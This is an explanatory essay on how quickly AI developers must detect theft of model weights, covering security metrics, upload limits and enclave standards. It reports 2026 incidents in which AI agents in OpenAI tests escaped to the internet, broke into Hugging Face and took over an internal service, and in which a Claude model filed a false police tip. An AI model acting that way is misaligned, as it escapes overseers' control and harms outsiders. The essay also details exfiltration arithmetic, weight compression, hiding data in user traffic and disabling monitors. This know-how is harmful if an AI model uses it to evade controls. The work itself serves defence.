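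Ransom notes can distort dwell time in the other direction, by shortening it. A ransomware gang usually locks a victim's files and demands payment, so it has to reveal itself. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers 44% of the time, found it themselves 41% of the time, and learned of it from outsiders the other 15%. When the attackers reveal themselves, dwell time measures how long they chose to wait, so a gang that works quickly lowers the median even if detection hasn't improved.

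Someone who steals model weights to use them has no such reason to come forward, so the espionage median of 122 days is probably a closer comparison than the overall median of 14 days. However, spies often stay to collect new information, which gives defenders more chances to notice them, while a thief who only wants the weights can leave as soon as the copy is complete.

Finally, security companies' data comes mainly from their own clients. Mandiant investigates organizations that call it in, so its figures leave out intrusions that victims handled alone. Those intrusions may have been less serious, and staff may have caught them sooner. Companies that pay CrowdStrike to watch their networks are probably quicker than average to notice an intruder. The net effect of these differences is hard to know. CrowdStrike's announcement also gives the 29-minute average without the number of intrusions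 used to calculate it. High-tech companies were the largest industry group in Mandiant's cases, at 17%, but that category is far broader than AI developers, and most of those companies have nothing like frontier model weights to steal.

### How long discovery took in two 2026 incidents

Two incidents in 2026, in which AI models acted outside the limits their developers intended, have unusually detailed public timelines. They were not weight thefts, and they should have been easier to discover than a theft by an outsider because the developers had extensive records of what their own models did.

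The first began during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the public internet on July 8. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, describes a weekend intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week. On July 19, OpenAI received the alert that started its own investigation. It connected its models to the breach on July 20 and disclosed this on July 21.

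| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet (July 8) | OpenAI's alert (July 19) | 11 days |
| Hugging Face breach begins (July 11) | Hugging Face detects it (July 13 to 16) | 2 to 5 days |
| Hugging Face breach begins (July 11) | OpenAI connects its agents to it (July 20) | 9 days |

Each of these is a defensible measure of how long discovery took. The agents had also downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face by July 13, six days before OpenAI's alert. That alert concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own network, and staff found the connection to Hugging Face only when they investigated.

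OpenAI had earlier warnings, which make the discovery date even harder to determine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to a test, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on July 5, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut the service down that day and closed the route the agents had used. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents found a new way out the next day.

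OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the first relevant alarm on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but no one at the company understood what was happening until nine days after the breach. Either date could count as discovery. The IAEA's definition of detection favours the later one because it requires someone to recognize a genuine attack. The assessment of the June 27 alarm did not lead to a response that would have prevented the breach, and a dwell time that stops at the first alert would not capture that failure.

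The second incident took longer to discover. A Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes this case and several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

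Discovery took 72 days, and notification took another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but it did little practical damage because they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to homicide investigators. The action was complete as soon as the model submitted the form, so a faster response between discovery on September 28 and notification on October 7 could not have prevented it. A time to contain measured from discovery would have started 72 days after the form was submitted.

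### What the metrics are good for

Security teams do not usually present these numbers as deadlines for stopping a theft, and they have good reasons to collect them.

One use of these figures is to track how attacks are changing. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, calls breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed". A biased sample can still reveal a trend if the bias stays roughly the same from year to year. CrowdStrike's clients may be unrepresentative, but a fall in breakout time from about 48 minutes to 29 among broadly similar clients probably reflects a real change in what criminals do. Mandiant's dwell times are harder to compare across years because the mix of attackers shifted so much.

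A company can also use these numbers to decide how to staff its defences. If criminals typically move to a second machine within half an hour, a team that reviews overnight alerts at nine in the morning will usually be too late to confine them to the first. The breach at Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Nobody can investigate an alarm in 27 seconds, so stopping the fastest intruders requires some automatic response. Because of the 22-second hand-off, Mandiant advises companies to treat even minor malware alerts as urgent.

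Managers can also use time to contain. *Mastering Security Incident Response Metrics*, from the training company ITU Online, recommends it as evidence in budget discussions and as a way to find where work stalls between departments. Mandiant's submission to NIST explains the second use in more detail. If collecting data takes ten minutes and validating the intrusion takes three hours, the company knows to spend its money on validation. Timing each stage separately works better for this than one overall mean, which can fall by half simply because nothing serious happened that month.

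The best argument for measuring dwell time is that it shows how long an intruder has to search. The intruder who spent 90 days in the network without reaching the weights might have reached them on day 91. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each day of reaching the weights. The chance of success is about 13% over 14 days and about 71% over 122 days. The 1% is invented, and a real intruder's chances would change as they learned more about the network, but cutting dwell time would reduce the risk in almost any version of this calculation. A company can also use dwell times to decide how long to keep its logs. Keeping them for 90 days is not enough if some intruders stay for more than a year.

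A company can use time to contain as the response time when it sets a detection deadline, as long as it measures from the alarm to the moment when data stops leaving. The average is the wrong figure to use, as it is for guards at a nuclear plant. A company with few real incidents can collect data by following Mandiant's advice to hire red teams, who imitate attackers, and time how long the defenders take to detect and stop them.

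## Can the physical rule be applied to computer networks?

The usual cyber metrics do not show whether an alarm came in time, but the rule that guards use might, since it does not require a physical barrier. Security specialists have been trying to apply the rule to computer networks since the 1990s. It works well when applied to copying data, but badly when applied to the break-in that comes first.

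### Time-based security

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, calls his version *time-based security*. Schwartau, in *Time-Based Security Fundamentals*, traces it to a visit to a Warsaw bar in 1996. In an article for Times Higher Education, he recalls working it out with a friend on bar napkins while their Polish hosts were five hours late. The formulas were ready for a journal two years later, in Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998). A network is secure, on this view, if

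P > D + R

P, the protection time, is how long the defences delay an attacker. D, the detection time, is how long the defenders take to notice the attack, and R is their response time.

This is the guards' rule with the terms rearranged. If an alarm comes after D seconds, the defenders have P - D seconds left, and they succeed if that is longer than R. The formula is cruder than the EASI calculation, though, because it omits the chance that a monitor misses the attack, which would make D effectively infinite.

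Schwartau explains the formula with a jewellery shop. A hammer gets through the window at once, so P is zero. The sensors detect the break-in within a second (D). The alarm then calls the police, who check the call and send a car. The robbers expect this to take two minutes (R). When P is zero, the thief has D + R to work in, which Schwartau calls the *exposure*. The shop's exposure is 121 seconds, and its owner should ask how much a robber can carry off in that time.

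Schwartau treats a company's network as if it were the shop window. In his example, a very good detection system notices an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five more to get to where they can act, and the fix takes another two, so the network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that he allows only five minutes for the journey to avoid embarrassing his audiences. He also says that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

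Schwartau sets P to zero because nobody knows its true value, not because firewalls and passwords are useless. New flaws appear daily, administrators forget to turn controls back on after maintenance, and a test shows only how well a network held up when it was tested. Assuming zero is even more pessimistic than halving a barrier's average delay, as some analysts do for nuclear sites, but there is also much less evidence about network defences.

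### File size divided by bandwidth

When an attack takes a shop's website offline, each minute of downtime may cost the shop about as much as the one before. A thief who copies data may need only the first minute, so the defender has to know how much data can leave the network in the time available.

In slides for the security conference Hack in Paris (2015), Schwartau multiplies the exposure time by the connection speed to find how much data can leave. If people detect and stop the attack in 527 seconds, 81.3 megabytes can leave over a T-1 line, an old type of business connection that carries about 1.5 million bits a second. If software detects and stops it in 600 milliseconds, 92 kilobytes can leave.

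The same calculation also gives a protection time. A thief needs as long to steal a file as its size divided by the link's bandwidth, the amount of data the link can carry per second. A 100-megabyte file on a link of 100 megabytes a second can be stolen in one second, so the theft succeeds if detection and response together take longer than that. On a link of 0.1 megabytes a second, the theft takes 1,000 seconds. Schwartau's company, with its exposure of 550 seconds, would stop it with more than seven minutes to spare. The company could still stop the theft at link speeds of up to about 0.18 megabytes a second (100 ÷ 550).

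For data theft, P is more than zero even if every software defence fails immediately, because the thief still has to move the file. Both P and D must count from the start of the transfer. If staff notice the break-in before then, they have extra time.

A slower link also gives monitoring software more chances to detect the theft in time. Suppose the software checks outgoing traffic once a minute, has a 10% chance of detecting the theft at each check, and the response takes nine minutes. During a 1,000-second transfer, only the first seven checks leave enough time to respond, and the chance that at least one of them detects the theft is 52%. If the company halves the link speed, the first 24 checks leave enough time and the chance rises to 92%. The number of useful checks more than triples because the transfer takes twice as long but the response still takes nine minutes.

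This assumes that the checks are independent, but a monitor that mistakes the stolen file for ordinary traffic at one check will probably make the same mistake at the next. Slowing the link also slows every legitimate user, which limits how much a company can slow it.

### A game between attacker and defender

Immediate detection does not help if nobody can respond in time. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of Ethiopian Airlines flight ET-702 from Addis Ababa to Rome. On February 17, 2014, the co-pilot told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva. His announcement shortened the detection time, but the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, so it could not escort the plane. The plane landed at 6:02 a.m., about two hours before the air force could have responded.

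Farhang and Grossklags model time-based security as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a system. The attacker attacks at regular intervals and needs the protection time, p, to succeed. The defender checks the system at regular intervals, needs time d to detect a compromise, and then time r to reset the system to a safe state. Each player's payoff is the share of time they control the system, minus the cost of their attacks or of their checks and resets.

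Their main result is that the best investment depends on how often the defender checks. Call the interval between attacks A and the interval between checks C. If C is shorter than A by at least p + d + r, the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

(A - C/2 - d - r) / A

The protection time does not appear in it. However long an attack takes, the next check comes on average half an interval after the attack succeeds, so a longer attack doesn't shorten the attacker's time in control. If C is longer than A by at least p + d + r, the defender's share is instead:

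(A + 2p) / 2C

Now the detection and response times have dropped out, and only the protection time is worth improving.

The difference is large in practice. Let p, d and r be 3, 10 and 1 days.

| | Attack every 100 days, check every 20 | Attack every 20 days, check every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's share of control | 79% | 13% |
| After halving d | 84% | 13% |
| After doubling p | 79% | 16% |

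The game fits a hijacked server, which the defender can win back, much better than it fits stolen data. A defender who controls the system 79% of the time does well in the game, but the attacker still holds the system for an average of 21 days after each attack. That could be ample time to copy a file, and resetting the server doesn't delete the attacker's copy.

Farhang and Grossklags also assume that the defender cannot detect an attack until it has succeeded. If success means that a usable copy has left, the defender always loses, whatever the values of d and r. To prevent a theft, the defender must be able to detect an attack in progress, and then the protection time matters regardless of how often the defender checks.

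A search for real values of the three times found very few. The VERIS Community Database held 5,856 reports of publicly disclosed incidents, of which 1,795 involved hacking or malware. Only 150 of those gave an exact discovery time, and the average was 198 days. Five gave an exact time from the initial compromise until data first left, ranging from two days to two months. Four of the five also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four, data began to leave before anyone discovered the intrusion. In one case, data began to leave after two days and the victim noticed after 15. Four cases are too few to generalize from, and thefts stopped early may never have become public.

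### Adding computers to the guards' method

Other researchers kept the physical method and extended it to include computers. They did this because the cameras, locks and sensors at a modern site run on networks, and a hacker can weaken them before anyone reaches the fence.

*Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) added hacking to EASI. It assumed that an intruder who gets into a network can cancel the detection and delay provided by everything the network controls. In the method Gordon and Wyss preferred, the chance of stopping a combined cyber and physical attack is 1 - (1 - a)(1 - b), where a is the chance that the network keeps the hacker out and b is the chance that the weakened physical defences still work.

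Suppose one network runs the fence, door and wall sensors on the made-up path to the vault. A successful hack leaves only the vault alarm, which goes off too late for guards who need 300 seconds, so b is zero. If the network keeps out 90% of hackers, the plant stops 90% of mixed attacks, compared with 97% of purely physical ones, and a sensible intruder starts with the hack. If it keeps out 98%, the intruder does better to climb the fence without hacking the network. Gordon and Wyss concluded that a site should balance its physical and cyber security, because strengthening one helps little while the other is weak.

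Researchers still use this kind of analysis. *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) reports a significant drop in protection when EASI includes a cyber attack on a model facility. In *Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities*, Evans, Sweet and colleagues (2025) had teams of experts attack and defend a hypothetical reactor site, beginning with a hack that disabled part of its protection. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describes exercises on three reactor designs in which hackers degraded the cameras, badge-operated locks and perimeter sensors.

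The Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT), a prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, treats computers as part of the intruder's route. In *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, MacDonald, Clements and colleagues represent a site as areas joined by paths, where an area can be a room or a level of access to a computer network. Each safeguard on a path has a chance of detection and a delay, as in EASI.

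PACRAT simulates many attacks with random outcomes. As on a physical path, the intruder moves stealthily until something detects them, then tries to finish before the response stops them. Hacking can change the rest of the route. For example, an intruder who gets into the access-control server can open every password-controlled lock on the site. The analyst then looks at which routes succeeded most often.

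MacDonald and colleagues first applied the tool to an electrical substation, where the intruder aimed to open a switch by hand or by computer. In later models, the intruder had to steal an object and get out with it. One system they assessed was much more secure than its operators had thought, because its alarms and access controls were separate.

PACRAT shows that the method can handle a network, but its inputs for the network are guesses. In the published example, a firewall, two-factor authentication and a program that controls network access all have the same values: a 25% chance of detection, and a delay of 6 against a fast intruder and 3 against a stealthy one. The delays look reversed, since a stealthy intruder is supposed to give up speed to avoid detection. MacDonald and colleagues call the values notional and acknowledge that the kind of test data available for physical safeguards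 is not widely available for cyber ones.

### Where the comparison with walls fails

More testing might not solve this problem. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, employs safecrackers to test safes. A "TL-15" rating means a safe can withstand a burglar with safecracking tools for 15 minutes of working time. Schneier (2001), in *Cyber Underwriters Lab?*, opposed a plan to give network products similar ratings, arguing that "computer attacks don't take time in the same way that safecracking does". Once someone has discovered a sophisticated attack, repeating it takes almost no effort, so a firewall that withstood experts for six months might delay the next attacker by a second.

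Those six months would not have helped the defender much anyway, because an attacker can buy the same firewall and practise on it at home, where the defender cannot detect the attempts. Burglars can also rehearse on a copy of a vault, but they still need time to cut through the real one.

Attackers on a network can also work in parallel. Suppose a company limits each of its ten servers to sending 0.1 megabytes a second. A thief who controls one server needs 1,000 seconds to send the 100-megabyte file, but a thief who controls all ten can send a tenth of it from each and finish in 100 seconds. The company has to cap the total that leaves its network, as well as the speed of each server. PACRAT would be a poor guide to such an attack because it simulates only one intruder at one site.

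Perhaps the most dangerous difference is that the intruder may take over the computer meant to raise the alarm. Someone with full control of a server can stop its monitoring software from reporting and remove any speed limit the server imposes on itself. That would shorten the protection time and prevent detection in one step, much as Gordon and Wyss assumed for a hacked plant. The company can reduce this risk by running the monitor and the speed limit on a separate machine that the server cannot control. That machine may also have flaws, but the intruder then has to break into two systems.

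### Where a network has the advantage

Unlike guards, a company that blocks a connection does not have to cross a site or overpower anyone. In Schwartau's nine-minute response, notifying someone and waiting for them to get into position takes seven minutes. Software that blocks the connection automatically avoids both steps.

The company can also restore a blocked connection if the alarm was false. It can therefore block first and investigate afterwards, so the response time doesn't include checking the alarm. Guards have much less freedom to shoot before checking. Schwartau's *Measure Your Security* makes the related point that using a second detector to verify the first works only if the reaction can be reversed.

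False alarms are still expensive if they cut off paying customers, so someone has to decide in advance which alarms justify cutting them off. Schwartau says he has seen companies almost stop working during an attack because they had no policy for responding. He recommends that management decide beforehand how staff should respond to each kind of alarm, so that staff can act first and call their managers and lawyers afterwards.

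Adding delay is also easier on a network. A company can lower the speed limit on outgoing data by changing a setting, whereas adding a minute of delay at a plant's vault may require rebuilding the door. But both the limit and the block work only if they cover every way out, and Schwartau warns that administrators do not know all the ways in and out of their networks.

### Which delays can be measured

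Researchers have tried to estimate how long a break-in takes. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, describes *compromise graphs*, which divide an attack into stages, such as breaching the perimeter and gaining higher privileges, and give an estimated time for each. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes a similar method, developed by Leversage and Byres, with three levels of attacker skill. A company can also hire a red team and divide the time the team spends by the number of breaches it achieves. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) calls this metric mean time to breach.

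These estimates can help a company choose between two network designs. Using them as the protection time is unsafe because one unknown flaw can reduce the real time to nearly zero, and because much of the time they measure may pass before any alarm goes off. Schwartau's assumption of zero protection time is better for setting a deadline.

| Delay | How to measure it | What can make the figure wrong |
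|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Rough estimates and red-team averages | A flaw that the defenders don't know about |
| Transfer | Data size divided by total outgoing bandwidth | An exit without a limit, or a thief who needs less data |
| Detection | Run a test attack and time it until the alarm | A method that the test did not include |
| Response | Time a drill from the alarm until data stops leaving | A real alarm at a worse hour than the drill |

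Only two of the delays in the table, breaking in and transfer, slow the thief down, because detection and response use up the defender's time. Of those two, the defender can calculate only the transfer time in advance, and it does not depend on the thief's skill at breaking in. The company controls the bandwidth if it has found every exit. The data size is harder to determine, because a thief may be able to compress the file or manage with only part of it.

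## How long does it take to send a model's weights out of a network?

To calculate the transfer time, a company needs the size of the smallest copy a thief could use and the rate at which the thief can send it out. As in Schwartau's formula, the response uses up part of that time. Counting from the moment the first data leaves:

detection deadline = (size of a usable copy ÷ outgoing rate) - response time

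Suppose the usable copy is one terabyte, the size of a model with 500 billion parameters (the learned numbers) stored at 16 bits each. An open link of 10 gigabits a second carries it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the company needs an hour to respond, the alarm must go off at least 47 minutes before the transfer starts. A thief who starts copying the weights immediately on reaching them will not have reached them by that deadline, so staff must recognize the attack from the break-in alone.

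| Outgoing rate | Time to send 1 terabyte | Latest useful alarm, with a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 47 minutes before the transfer starts |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes after it starts |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours 13 minutes | 21 hours 13 minutes after |
| 0.1 terabytes a day (about 9 megabits a second) | 10 days | 9 days 23 hours after |

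At 0.1 terabytes a day, staff who need a whole day to stop the theft can still do so if an alarm sounds by the end of day 9. At 1 gigabit a second, the alarm would have to sound almost 22 hours before the transfer began.

An hour is a plausible response time for a company that has prepared. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights. But the access had been open for several weeks by then, longer than the ten-day transfer would take. A large transfer might set off alarms that a misused key did not. Still, the case suggests that a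 company is more likely to miss the deadline because it detects the theft late than because it responds slowly.

### Upload limits

A low limit on outgoing data is useful only if the company can still serve its customers. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that this might be possible because a large model's weights are much larger than the text it writes. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total data that leaves the inference servers. If the servers send out less data over the model's lifetime than the weights contain, even an attacker who controls all of them cannot send out a full copy over the network.

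A developer that expected to run its best model on vastly more text than the model was trained on would do better to spend more on training and get a better model. Greenblatt therefore expects such a model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt concludes that a model might generate roughly as many tokens as it has parameters.

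That conclusion is at the optimistic end of the range, since 100 times the training data would be 2,000 tokens per parameter. But much of this text is users' input to the model, which doesn't have to leave the data centre. The company can also keep the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts inside.

The company can greatly compress the text that has to leave the protected data centre by using a second, weaker model whose theft it could tolerate. Copies of the weak model run inside and outside the data centre. Both make the same predictions about what the strong model will write, so the data centre only has to send enough information to correct them. Fabien Roger tested this with small models and needed less than 1 bit per token, compared with roughly 36 bits for plain text. Greenblatt thinks 0.1 bits per token might be possible, but probably only with further measures, such as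 training the strong model to be more predictable to the weak one.

Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the 8 billion books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The result depends heavily on the compression. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights, and as plain text they would be 36 times as large.

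It depends just as heavily on the size of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic described its own weights as "multi-terabyte", which suggests they were far smaller than 100 terabytes. Even the most compressed version of the 8 billion books would be twice as large as a model with 5 terabytes of weights. Greenblatt had warned that more efficient training methods could make future models smaller than the calculation assumed.

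Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that attackers could not extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt also saw about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without that guarantee. These are one person's guesses after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and Greenblatt disclaims expertise in security. They are still useful because they distinguish making theft over the network impossible from making it slower, which is much easier.

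### More traffic and smaller models

Greenblatt acknowledges that the main uncertainty is how much text a model will produce for each parameter. A billion users who each received 10,000 tokens a day would together receive the equivalent of a book for everyone on Earth in only 80 days.

Limiting outgoing data is harder when a service produces images, speech and video as well as text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates that a user who receives ten pages of text a day needs 240,000 bits of outgoing data. Adding one image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video raises this to 9.2 billion bits, more than 38,000 times as much. A company that serves all of these from one set of servers needs such a high limit that it barely slows a thief down. The paper suggests keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The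 language model then only has to send text to those systems, so its servers can have a low limit.

Smaller models are also harder to protect. Developers often train them on far more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because they expect to run them heavily and the extra data makes a cheap model better. Greenblatt's example is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such a model generates a lot of text relative to its size, so a limit on outgoing data that is high enough to serve its users also lets an attacker send out its weights sooner. Losing such a model would usually be less serious than losing the best one, but a developer may still want to prevent it.

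Even if total output is many times larger than the weights, a thief can't use all of it, because most of it is answers to real customers, who may notice if the answers become strange or worse. The thief probably has to hide the weights in a small share of the traffic, which makes the transfer slower than the limit alone would imply.

### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold model weights. The controls are among more than 100 new security measures, and Anthropic considers these controls more experimental than the other measures it highlights, many of which are established practice elsewhere.

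The limits are meant to work with alarms, so that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems. This implies they weren't that low in 2025. Setting up the limits had already been useful because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

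In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still claimed only that the controls make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, goes further and reports that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless it has an explicit exception.

Anthropic has also moved towards *air-gapped* networks, which are not connected to outside networks. In its May 2026 safety roadmap, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes to find out how much productivity it would lose by isolating its networks, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not focus on corresponding physical security.

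Anthropic's descriptions of its limits do not give the rate, perhaps because the figure would help an attacker. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long a theft would take or how early an alarm would have to come. According to the February report, these protections are not meant to stop state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights. The state-sponsored programs are probably the most capable of a slow, well-hidden transfer.

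### How compression shortens the theft

A thief may not need to send the weights at full size. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they are limited by the need to answer users quickly. Without that constraint, a thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage afterwards with some extra training.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026) tested how far weights can be compressed, using two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It compared the models before and after compression on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

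| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU before | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The second row is the paper's main result, which it describes as 16-fold compression with a 1.6% loss of accuracy. The compression is actually closer to 14-fold, and the loss is 1.6 percentage points. When the existing method used for comparison compressed the model to that size, the model did no better than guessing.

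The repair training for the smaller model used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. To check whether this training alone could have taught the model what it knew, the researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights. That model scored 25.6, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights. A thief still needs computing power and training data after the theft, but only a tiny fraction of what the developer needed.

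MMLU may make the repaired model look closer to the original than it is. The model's average error (log loss) in predicting ordinary web text rose noticeably, from 3.28 to 3.69. The test also doesn't show whether a frontier model's more complex abilities, such as carrying out long programming tasks, would survive the same treatment.

The evidence about larger models is weaker. Larger models seemed easier to compress when the researchers measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, still matched closely at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. But a close match doesn't guarantee a working model, and the researchers did not run full tests of how well the Llama models worked after compression. Qwen2-7B lost more accuracy than the smaller Qwen model at similar levels of compression, but it had only a twentieth as much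 repair training, so this comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

The reductions are also relative to weights stored at 16 bits per parameter. According to the paper, companies commonly serve models at 8 or even 4 bits. If a company's weights already take up 4 bits per parameter, the 1.15-bit setting would cut the transfer time by a factor of about 3.5.

If a 16-fold reduction worked on the one-terabyte model, the copy would shrink to 62.5 gigabytes. At 0.1 terabytes a day, it would leave the network in 15 hours instead of 10 days. With a one-hour response, the deadline for detection would be 14 hours after the transfer starts, so an alarm on day 9 would be more than a week late.

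The paper tried to prevent this by training a model to have weights that were harder to compress. The compressed copy was only 3% to 10% larger, which would add at most an hour and a half to the 15-hour transfer. A second defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The paper found that a thief could still recover a working layer with little computation, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

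### The chance of getting away with it

The paper also models a whole theft through an inference server. The defender limits outgoing traffic to what users need and checks that it has the expected format, so the attacker opens many user accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to them. The time this takes, in days, is

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the compression ratio, so c = 16 means the copy is a sixteenth of the original size. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry stolen data. The printed formula puts c in the numerator and sets it to 1/32, which is equivalent to dividing by 32. Using 32 in the numerator would overestimate the transfer time about a thousandfold.

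The example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 100 million daily users. The attacker controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data sent to them. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
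| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The 32-fold figure exceeds any reduction in the Qwen tests, where a 28-fold reduction had already lowered the MMLU score by 8 points. Even so, compression matters less than what the service offers its users, since adding a single image a day shortens the theft by a factor of 51.

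To estimate how often thefts succeed, the paper assumes that the defender has the same chance, p, of detecting the attack each day. A theft that takes T days then has a (1 - p)^T chance of finishing undetected. If p is 1%, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 shortens the theft to 6.25 days and raises its chance of success to 94%. To bring that chance back down to 37%, the defender would need a 15% chance of detecting the attack each day.

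This formula assumes that the defender stops the theft as soon as they detect it. If the response takes time, detection near the end of the transfer comes too late, so the response time should be subtracted from T. If staff take five days to respond, the 100-day theft succeeds 38% of the time, only slightly more than before. The compressed theft succeeds 99% of the time because the defender must detect it within the first day and a quarter to stop it.

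A constant daily chance of detection is a strong simplification. The paper acknowledges that a more active attacker might be easier to detect, in which case compression offers a second advantage. The thief could still take 100 days, rather than 6.25, and send a sixteenth as much each day, which might be much harder to notice. However, compressing the weights uses computing power on the victim's servers, and the paper's model leaves out the chance that someone notices this.

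### A cap that does not need an alarm

If a company could make the transfer slow enough, detecting the theft would matter much less. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for the most sensitive models. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from RAND's 2024 report, means protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

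Under the draft standard, the weights stay in *weight enclaves*, isolated areas inside an air-gapped network. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. The company would still monitor traffic and respond to alarms, but Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

According to the standard, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. To reduce those outputs, a company can remove the model's reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

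A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose a company wants a theft of the one-terabyte model to take two years, by which time the model may be out of date. It can then let out about 1.4 gigabytes a day. At ten pages each, that is enough plain text for about 46,000 users. If a thief can compress the model 16-fold, the safe limit falls to 86 megabytes a day, or about 2,900 users. Compressing the answers to 1 bit per token would raise the two figures to roughly 1.6 million and 100,000. (All of this assumes that the thief can use every outgoing bit, which is pessimistic.)

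A service with 100 million users would far exceed any of these limits, but use by a company's own researchers might fit within them. The standard is mainly meant for internal research. It predicts that when AI can do most AI research, a developer will get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access. Even internal use could be hard to keep within the limits, because AI agents can generate far more text than the people they work for. The standard suggests reducing the protected model's output, for example by having it write only high-level plans for experiments and leaving the details to less capable models outside the enclave.

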